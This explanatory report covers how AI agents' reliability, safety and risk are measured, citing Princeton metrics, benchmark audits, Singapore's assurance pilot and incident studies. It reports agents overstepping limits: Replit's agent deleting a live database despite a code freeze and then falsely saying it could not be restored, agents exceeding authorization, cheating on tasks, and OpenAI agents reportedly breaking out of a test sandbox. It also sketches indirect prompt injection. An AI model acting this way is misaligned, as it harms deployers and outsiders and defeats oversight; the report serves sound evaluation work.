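Newer agents are still inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in real software products, gave each agent three attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 88% of the tasks at least once but only 59% all three times. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 83% and 58%. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports that in areas such as airline and retail service, leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of tasks in one attempt. In March 2026 it released harder tasks that require the agent to find the rules in a company's documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of these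 in one attempt and 9.3% four times in a row.

### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions, with the model's randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. They then reran the tasks with one kind of change at a time.

| Test | What the team changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, in the style of real users' messages | Typing errors, abbreviations, sentence fragments |
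| Tool faults | Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault | A timeout or a server error |
| Changed formats | Tools returned the same data in another form, or had renamed inputs | "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" |

After each task, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. The team also scored the harm done by rule violations, but kept that safety score separate because an average could hide rare disasters.

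### Measuring consistency

Let *p* be the share of a task's runs that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Four successes in five attempts give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Five failures score 1, the same as five successes, so the score means little without the accuracy.

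Five runs are also so few that an unstable agent can look more stable than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five runs cannot split evenly. One that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five runs and appearing perfectly consistent.

The team's preprint had a mistake in the formula for this measure, so any task whose five runs did not all have the same outcome scored zero. Four readers reported the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. The old scores are still useful as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks, they range from 31% to 77% across 13 agents. One agent succeeded in 78.5% of its runs, but had the same outcome in all five runs on only half of the tasks. Another succeeded in 32.1% of its runs, but had the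 same outcome in all five on 69% of the tasks, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same ones.

The study also compares the steps in the action records. Suppose an agent finds the customer, finds the booking and cancels it in one run, but finds the booking before the customer in the next. Both runs use the same tools equally often, so consistency in the types of step is 1. (The study calculates this as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) To score the order of the steps, the tester divides the number of edits needed to turn one list into the other by the length of the longer list, then subtracts the result from 1. In this example, two edits in three steps give 0.33.

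Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs. It is *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the quantities. If a task costs $0.10 on average with a standard deviation of $0.05, *v* is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. The overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and resources.

Step scores count an extra look-up as heavily as an extra refund. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 14% to 18% of agents' steps in τ-bench changed the database, but that these steps largely determined success. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled the airline tasks, each extra or missing database change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. Part of this difference arises because the grading depends mainly on the final database. Even so, a deployer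 learns more by comparing only the steps that change the database than by comparing all steps.

### Measuring robustness

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, robustness to rewording is 0.9. As with drift, changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the tester should also compare results task by task.

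The tool-fault test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. According to the study's pseudocode, the test software itself retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore received a lasting fault in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it had about a 19% chance of meeting at least one. If every fault had reached the agent, the chance would have been 89%.

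Rewording a request without changing the task is also harder than it looks. One of the study's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city the question means. Someone should read each new version to check that it is no easier than the original and keeps all the facts.

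### Measuring predictability

Predictability is whether an agent's confidence indicates how likely it is to have succeeded. For calibration, the tester sorts the tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculates

1 − Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*y*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of tasks in a group, *N* the total number, *y*ᵦ the share of the group that succeeded and *c*ᵦ the group's average confidence.

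Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident about its successes than about its failures. The tester pairs every success with every failure and calculates the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds at three tasks with confidence of 95, 90 and 60, and fails at two with confidence of 80 and 50. The success has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so discrimination is 0.83. Confidence scores assigned at random would give about 0.5.

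An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help staff find the tasks that went wrong. The study uses 1 minus the Brier score as its overall predictability score because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Calibration can improve even if an agent gets no better at judging its own work. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration score of 0.55 when it succeeds at half its tasks and 0.85 when it succeeds at 80%.

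A reviewer on the preprint review site PREreview objected that the wording of the prompt can change how confident a model says it is. Rabanser and colleagues answer that asking the agent how confident it is is the only practical method, because people who rent a model usually cannot see its internal probabilities and a separate judge adds cost and delay.

### What the study found

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the results for both benchmarks together.

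| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 55% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

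Rewording hurt performance more than tool faults did, though probably in part because the fault test was mild. The harm from rewording was mainly on GAIA. Most leading models handled reworded airline requests well, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few tools to choose from, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, although nearly all agents remained overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy by skipping the tasks where their confidence was lowest, and the gains were modest. The most accurate agent in the tracker had a discrimination score of 0.54, hardly better than guessing.

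Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Small models may also score well on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used. The least reliable agent in the tracker completes only one task in six but still has a reliability score of 0.69, which leaves the score little room to rise. The gap is narrower when agents are compared by how far they fall short of perfection. The most reliable agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the least reliable agent's (25.4% against 83.3%), and its shortfall in reliability is 58% lower (0.13 against 0.31). In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly. Extending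 their trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years, but they do not expect this because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

As of late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker had no results for later models, so the study does not show how consistent the current leading models are.

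### Errors in the airline tasks

The original airline tasks were unreliable. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, checked every task and found reference answers that broke the airline's policy. One answer gave a delayed passenger a $150 certificate, although the policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the reservation, and this passenger wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed the task. Also, 31 of the 50 customer instructions lacked a necessary detail, such as which of two credit cards to use. The team estimated that faulty tasks limited airline scores to about 70%.

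The corrections changed the ranking of the three models the team tested.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

Some of the gains may come from fuller instructions, which could have made tasks easier as well as fairer.

Citing this audit, Rabanser and colleagues counted 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty and used only the other 26. Faulty tasks can raise or lower reliability scores. A wrong reference answer can make a good agent fail every time, so it looks consistent but overconfident. A vague instruction can lead the simulated customer to choose a different card in each run, so the agent looks inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration was noticeably better on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50, but consistency was not reliably better.

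*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), an earlier study of GPT-4o, also suggests that removing faulty tasks does not eliminate the inconsistency. A standard agent completed 42% of all 50 airline tasks in one attempt and 20% five times in a row. Without the faulty tasks, these figures rose to 60% and 32%, so the five-in-a-row rate was still only about half the single-attempt rate.

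Dropping the faulty tasks leaves a very small test of 26 tasks, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. An agent whose runs agree on 77% of tasks is only three tasks ahead of one whose runs agree on 65%. Sierra has since included corrections from users in τ³-bench, the 2026 version.

### One design for each benchmark

The Princeton team used a single harness for each benchmark and acknowledges that other harnesses could give quite different results. The PREreview reviewer considers this an important omission, because developers improve reliability mainly through the harness, for example by adding retries or requiring a person to approve certain steps.

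The GPT-4o study supports this objection. It also tested a design that reformulates the input before the agent acts on it. On the tasks without known faults, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 60% to 63%, while the rate of success five times in a row rose from 32% to 45%. The second gain is only four tasks out of 31, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that a design change can improve consistency more than accuracy.

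Cuadron and colleagues made the agent ask the customer for confirmation before every database change, and reminded it of the relevant rules at that point. On the corrected airline tasks, these changes and a shorter conversation history together raised Qwen3-Thinking's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.2% and GPT-5's from 78.9% to 82.0%. A simulated customer gave the confirmations, and real customers may approve a change without reading it.

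### Systems that only answer

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats consistency, robustness and predictability as relevant to AI systems in general. Tests using repeated runs, reworded requests and confidence ratings work equally well for a chatbot that only explains refund rules, as long as the grader checks whether each answer is right and not whether the wording matches.

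Customer-service agents can also score well on consistency by failing consistently. New York's business chatbot answered the question about housing vouchers correctly only once in eleven tries. Its outcome consistency on that question would be (2 × 1/11 − 1)², or 0.67, which is fairly high.

Tool-fault tests apply to a chatbot that searches documents. If the search times out, the chatbot should tell the user so instead of inventing a rule. Tests with changed data formats matter if the chatbot reads structured data such as a price list. Comparing sequences of steps is mainly useful for agents, and checking the final state of a database makes sense only for a system that can change it. For systems that act or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues add tests of whether people can stop or reverse a failure and whether they can audit and restrict what the system does.

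### Whether reliability needs its own measure

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures unless accuracy is perfect, in reply to critics who think sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail very differently, like agents A and B above.

The critics are partly right, because the measures depend to some extent on accuracy. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs cannot have an outcome consistency below (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, while one that succeeds in half of its runs could score close to zero. The difference between a consistent and an inconsistent agent shrinks as accuracy rises, but it still matters at high accuracy if the agent handles many requests. At 99% accuracy, an airline agent that handles 10,000 requests a day makes 100 mistakes a day, and staff can find them much faster if they all concern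 the same kind of ticket. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan believe that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stops mattering, though they did not derive that range from the experiments.

Consistency is also not always desirable. A writing assistant that produces the same story every time is of little use, and an agent that can reach a result by several methods may cope better when one of them fails. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise deployers to drop or reweight measures that conflict with the system's purpose. An airline might reasonably ignore the order in which its agent looks things up but insist that passengers with the same case get the same refund.

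How reliable an agent needs to be depends mainly on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works unsupervised. Such an agent would get 100 of 1,000 refund decisions wrong. The airline could save time by reviewing only the half with the lowest confidence scores, but with a discrimination score of 0.54, that half would contain only slightly more than half of the errors.

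## Risk and a coding agent that deleted a database

An airline can usually correct a wrong refund, but some agents can do far more damage in a single step. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of a business that had told it to change nothing. Replit's service builds apps from requests in plain language.

The business was SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,190 company profiles.

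The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that Replit's restore function had worked after all. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said the function also reverses database changes. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, which the agent also broke.

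Most of these details come from Lemkin and his company. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data during development work and said this "should never be possible". The agent's messages are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes one in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce such an explanation even if something else caused it to run the commands.

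Within 72 hours, Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve the restore function and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit also gave the agent access to its documentation on restoring data. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze.

### Tests that would have revealed the danger

The agent would have passed a test of whether it could build a working app, since Lemkin had a prototype within hours, but four other checks might have exposed the problem.

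| Check | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| List everything the agent can change, then try to delete a dummy record from the live data | Development work and the live app shared one database |
| In a copy of the system, tell the agent to change nothing, then give it more work | The instruction did not reliably prevent changes |
| Make some database queries in that copy return nothing | The agent sometimes responded with destructive commands |
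| Delete the copy and restore it | Restoring worked, whatever the agent said |

The first check takes minutes and needs no language model. It would have been enough to prevent the deletion, because an agent cannot delete data it has no access to. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the preview and development databases were the same one. The second and third checks need many runs, because an agent may obey an instruction in nine runs and break it in the tenth.

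### Likelihood and severity

An accuracy score counts a deleted database and a mislabelled button as one error each. Risk weighs each kind of failure by its cost. If a failure of type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and costs *s*ᵢ, the expected loss per run is

Σ *p*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ.

Suppose one agent errs in 5% of runs and each error costs $10. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $10, or $0.50 a run. A second agent errs in only 0.1% of runs, but each error costs $10,000. Its expected loss is $10 a run, which is 20 times the first agent's even though it errs 50 times less often.

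The second agent can look safe for a long time because it has a 90% chance of getting through 100 runs without an error. Over 1,000 runs, though, it has a 63% chance of causing at least one $10,000 loss. A small shop might not be able to absorb that loss as a large company could, so a deployer also needs to know the largest single loss it can afford.

### The Princeton safety score

The Princeton study of agent reliability also scored safety. For the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues had an LLM judge look for four kinds of violation in the record of each run: unauthorized changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. The judge rated each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1.0) in severity, and the worst violation in a run set that run's severity. The score is

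1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity in those runs).

Suppose 8 of 100 runs contain a violation, 6 of them low and 2 high. The average severity is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 8, or 0.44, and the safety score is 1 − 0.08 × 0.44, or 0.965. An agent with 14 low violations and no others would get the same score, so a deployer should also look at the number of violations at each level.

The weights can reverse a ranking. If the $10 errors above count as low violations and the $10,000 errors as high ones, the first agent scores 0.9875 and the second 0.999. The second looks safer because a high violation is weighted only four times as heavily as a low one, but its expected loss is 20 times as high.

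Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their reliability average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, because an agent can commit severe violations and still have a high safety score. For example, an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs has a safety score of 0.99. If it scores 0.80 on each of consistency, robustness and predictability, including safety would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85.

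Newer models broke the rules much less often in the study. Most violations were of low or medium severity, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. But running 26 airline tasks five times each gives only 130 runs, so a violation that occurs in 1% of runs has a 27% chance of never appearing.

### What makes a failure severe

A mistake that does little harm in one system can ruin a business in another, largely because of what the agent is permitted to do. The commands that deleted SaaStr's records would not have mattered much in a separate test database. A deployer can limit an agent to reading data, cap the refunds it may issue or require a person to approve deletions. Unlike an instruction in capitals, these limits hold whatever the model writes, if software outside the model enforces them.

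Severity also depends on whether someone can undo the action. If a working backup reduces the $10,000 loss to $500, the second agent's expected loss falls from $10 to $0.50 a run, even though the model is no better. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to NIST, describes undo mechanisms as especially critical when nobody checks an agent's actions before they take effect. A backup cannot recall an email or make leaked data private again. Separate databases don't remove the danger entirely, because a developer eventually has to transfer changes to the live one. According to Replit's documentation, this can cause downtime or data loss without careful planning.

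Connections to other systems can spread the damage. If one agent's wrong output becomes another's starting point, the error may pass through several steps before anyone notices it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The case shows that testers need to isolate an agent before giving it a chance to do harm.

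Hugging Face had no part in that evaluation, and the harm from a deployment often reaches people outside it. Lemkin could accept a risk to his own work, but the records also concerned more than 1,200 executives. If an agent leaks such data, a calculation that includes only the deployer's losses will understate the severity.

### What a clean test proves

Severe failures are often rare, and a test can easily miss a rare failure. As in the compliance tests, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the failure rate. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test still allows at 95% confidence:

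*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent that causes a $10,000 loss in 0.1% of runs would get through a 300-run test without a failure 74% of the time. After a clean test, the deployer could rule out an expected loss above about $100 a run, but not a smaller one.

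Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts. *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems*, a report on a pilot by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, includes a guest article by a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI that puts the number at about 10,000. That many prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, because 1 − 0.9999^10,000 is 0.63. Even 95% confidence takes about 30,000. The correction strengthens the article's main point, that testers cannot find rare failures by sheer volume. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases.

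Testing under conditions that make a failure likely is more efficient. Suppose database queries come back empty in one session in 1,000, and the agent deletes data in one in ten of those sessions. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000, so a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a deletion. If every test session includes an empty result, 29 sessions are enough. To estimate the overall rate, the tester multiplies the failure rate in those sessions by how often the condition occurs in real use. This works only for conditions that someone has thought of, which is a good reason to collect reports of incidents and near misses.

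### Agents that exceed their authority

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* to test whether agents do more than their users have authorized. They built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. In one task, the user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The agent has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer histories and a manager's mailbox. Unlike MAC-Bench, the test does not depend on pressure from a boss or a deadline.

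A fixed rule checked each tool call against a list of unauthorized actions, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers call taking these unauthorized actions "authorization drift", using "drift" for behaviour within a single run. The study covers 13 models, including these five.

| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its authority | Completed the task within its authority |
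|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs. Llama-4-Maverick rarely did so, but it completed few tasks, so its low rate is poor evidence of restraint. In 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one model finished without exceeding its authority, so most of the overreach was avoidable.

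More structure around the model did not solve the problem. When a framework made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting, its violation rate fell from 61% to 8%, but among the runs without a violation, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

These rates do not show how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because every task offers a tempting shortcut. The researchers also kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs had taken one of the shortcuts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of those trial runs, which may partly explain why it has the highest rate. A person who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. The study does not score severity, so an unnecessary look at a customer's history counts as much as an unauthorized change.

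A second source of evidence covers newer models. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its results, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

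The table combines figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with those that InternetUA reports for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

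The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and a deployer can reasonably use it when choosing a model. Small differences are less informative, because an average of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. That would matter a lot to a deployer whose work resembles that scenario. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% can't be compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 57.1% in the authorization study, because the two tests count different actions.

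Automated graders may miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an LLM to search for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

Cheating rates measure how likely a model is to cheat, and most of the test tasks have low stakes. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Anthropic research from August 2026, cited by InternetUA, gives this view some support. In it, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in more serious ways. Still, a cheating rate from low-stakes tasks is no substitute for testing an agent on a copy of the system it will control.

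### Hostile instructions in content

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in emails, web pages or documents to misuse an agent that reads them. The Princeton study left out deliberate attacks, so its reliability scores do not measure this risk.

A tester can measure it in an isolated copy of the system by adding hostile test content to the material the agent reads. The tester then checks the action record for forbidden actions and reports the share of attempts that succeeded at each severity level. As in compliance testing, the tester should also check that the agent still completes its legitimate tasks.

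Public competitions give an idea of how often attacks succeed. In a month-long challenge in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. The two events used different models and tasks, so they do not show a trend.

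Attackers can keep trying, so a success rate per attempt is misleading. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures. The deployer needs to estimate how many attempts the system will face and limit what a successful one could do. An attacker has little to gain from an agent that can only summarize public web pages, but an agent that can also read private files and send messages needs much stricter testing.

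### Whether severity scores are guesses

A fair objection to severity scores is that they are often guesses presented as precise numbers. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and their data don't show that a high violation is exactly four times as bad as a low one. After the deletion, Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, but such a rating is of little use without a definition of what 50 or 100 means.

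Counting errors without rating their severity still involves a guess about severity, because it gives every failure the same weight. Some costs are easy to estimate from records, such as the price of an hour's downtime or the average wrong refund. For the rest, a deployer can define each severity level by its consequences (for example, "high" means permanent loss of customer data) and have two people rate the same failures separately. If they often disagree, the definitions need revising.

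Many decisions do not require a precise estimate of how severe an error would be, because any reasonable estimate leads to the same choice. The agent that errs in 0.1% of runs has a higher expected loss than the one that makes $10 errors in 5% of runs whenever its errors cost more than $500 each. The deployer only has to judge whether losing a database would cost more than $500.

The likelihood of a failure is often less certain than its cost. After 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could be 1% or one in a million, a 10,000-fold difference, and few estimates of what a lost database would cost are that far apart. When the deployer can't afford the possible loss, removing the agent's permission to delete the data is safer than relying on either estimate. A shop does not need to know whether losing its customer records would cost $50,000 or $500,000 to decide that a coding agent should not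 be able to delete them.

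## Choosing tests for a deployment: seventeen applications in Singapore

Few deployers have the time or money to test everything, so they must choose which failures to look for. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, shows how 17 of them chose. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), paired the 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Each system had to be live or intended to go live, and the tester had to be independent of the organization that built or ran it. Twelve systems served the deployer's own staff and five served outside users.

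The pilot is good evidence of how organizations choose tests. Because the organizers did not ask for the test results, it does not show how well the systems worked or whether the tests caught the failures that later mattered.

The table gives the number of systems tested for each risk, as the AI Verify Foundation reports it.

| Risk | Systems |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, including missing information and lack of robustness | 15 |
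| Breach of rules that apply to the particular use | 9 |
| Unsafe or offensive content | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 5 |
| Unfair bias | 5 |
| Weak security | 3 |
| Disclosure of private data | 3 |
| Too little information for users | 1 |

Inaccuracy came first because 15 of the systems summarized text, 13 answered from retrieved documents and 12 extracted data, and the main errors in all these tasks are wrong or missing facts. Many deployers were banks, insurers or health organizations, which had to follow strict rules long before they used AI. Content safety mattered most for systems open to the public. Bias is most serious when a system ranks or selects people, which few of these did.

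The same heading could cover very different dangers. Fourtitude, which supplies chatbots to public bodies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there. CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks suspicious messages, worried that scammers would trick it into labelling a fraud as genuine.

The list has no entry for drift or human factors. Most tests took two to four weeks, which is too short to learn much about drift. But in 12 of the systems a person was supposed to be involved before the output took effect, and testers could have planted errors to measure how many that person caught.

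### A hospital's report summaries

Changi General Hospital's system summarizes reports on colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a camera) and on the tissue that doctors remove during them. It also follows a US guideline to recommend when the patient should have the next colonoscopy. The hospital hoped to use the system widely without someone checking every summary, so it needed an automatic test it could trust. It had been using an off-the-shelf score for summary quality. Such scores may give every claim equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps (growths in the bowel) can make the whole summary worthless.

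AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe instead checked the steps inside the system. Experts labelled about 100 anonymized reports with eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and with the correct recommendation. A program then checked the system's facts and its recommendation separately. SoftServe also wrote the guideline as rules in code, so a program could work out which recommendation followed from any set of facts.

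Checking one stage of a system by itself is called component testing, and it helps to locate an error.

| Facts | Recommendation | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | The system handled this report correctly |
| All right | Wrong | The system misapplied the guideline |
| Some wrong | Wrong | The system misread the report and may also have misapplied the guideline |
| Some wrong | Right | The system misread the report, but this time the error made no difference |

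When the system gets both the facts and the recommendation wrong, the tester can run those wrong facts through the coded guideline. If the code gives the same recommendation as the system, the system's only error was misreading the facts.

The hospital's results are confidential, but the AI Verify Foundation reports that some recommendations were right even though the system had the facts wrong. Suppose a simplified guideline calls for an early return if a patient has at least five polyps or any polyp of 10 mm or more. A patient has six polyps, one of them 12 mm, and the system counts only four. It still recommends an early return because of the large polyp. If it makes the same mistake with a patient whose six polyps are all smaller than 10 mm, that patient will wait too long. A test that checked only the recommendation would miss the counting error until it included such a patient.

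The test also showed that the tester's coded guideline did not cover a few unusual cases. Asking a model for one fact at a time appeared significantly more accurate than asking for all eight at once, which gave the hospital a specific change to try. SoftServe also suggested showing the source text beside each fact so a reviewer could check it quickly.

The whole exercise took about 30 hours of staff time, but 100 reports give only a rough score. If 95 of the recommendations were right, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. SoftServe also acknowledged that so few reports could not represent the variety of real ones.

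### A bank's client emails

Standard Chartered's system drafts emails to wealth-management clients, using their financial details and the bank's views on the market. A relationship manager reviews each draft. The bank and its tester, PwC, narrowed nine kinds of risk to two: breaches of the bank's internal rules and loss of trust or reputation. They then turned these risks into qualities they could measure, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025).

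| Quality | Metric |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Rates of invented statements and of contradictions with the input data |
| Completeness, coherence and engagement | Share of the related requirements that a draft meets |
| Internal compliance | Share of the bank's requirements that a draft meets, such as avoiding words that promise a result |
| Robustness | Similarity between drafts from the same input, from −1 to 1 |

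PwC made a checklist of the requirements in the system prompt and had an LLM judge check each draft against it. Experts also graded some of the drafts to check the judge. This method shows whether the model follows its instructions, but if the bank forgot to include one of its rules in the prompt, the checklist will lack it too. A compliance officer should therefore compare the checklist with the bank's actual rules.

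The property PwC called robustness is closer to consistency, since the input stays the same. Similarity of wording is also a poor measure of consistency. Two drafts could score as nearly identical even if one suggests putting 5% of a client's savings into shares and the other suggests 50%, while two sound drafts in different styles could score lower.

The bank began with 20 invented clients and two drafts for each, and later worked with PwC to add more, including unusual cases. The bank's staff spent about 100 hours on the exercise and PwC's staff about 520. LLM use cost a few hundred dollars. Much of the work went into writing realistic client profiles and turning the bank's requirements into prompts for the judge.

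### A system that scores interview answers

MIND Interview, a Taiwanese company, sells a system that scores job candidates' answers to an employer's three most important questions. Only hiring managers see the scores. The company was mainly concerned about bias, because recruitment laws in many places forbid it. Fairly AI tested the system by assigning identical answers to invented candidates of different sexes and races and comparing their scores. The pass mark was an impact ratio of 80% (AI Verify Foundation's *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (2025)).

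A perturbation test can detect only the effect of what it changes, which here is the candidate's stated sex or race, so an employer also needs a parity test on its real applicants.

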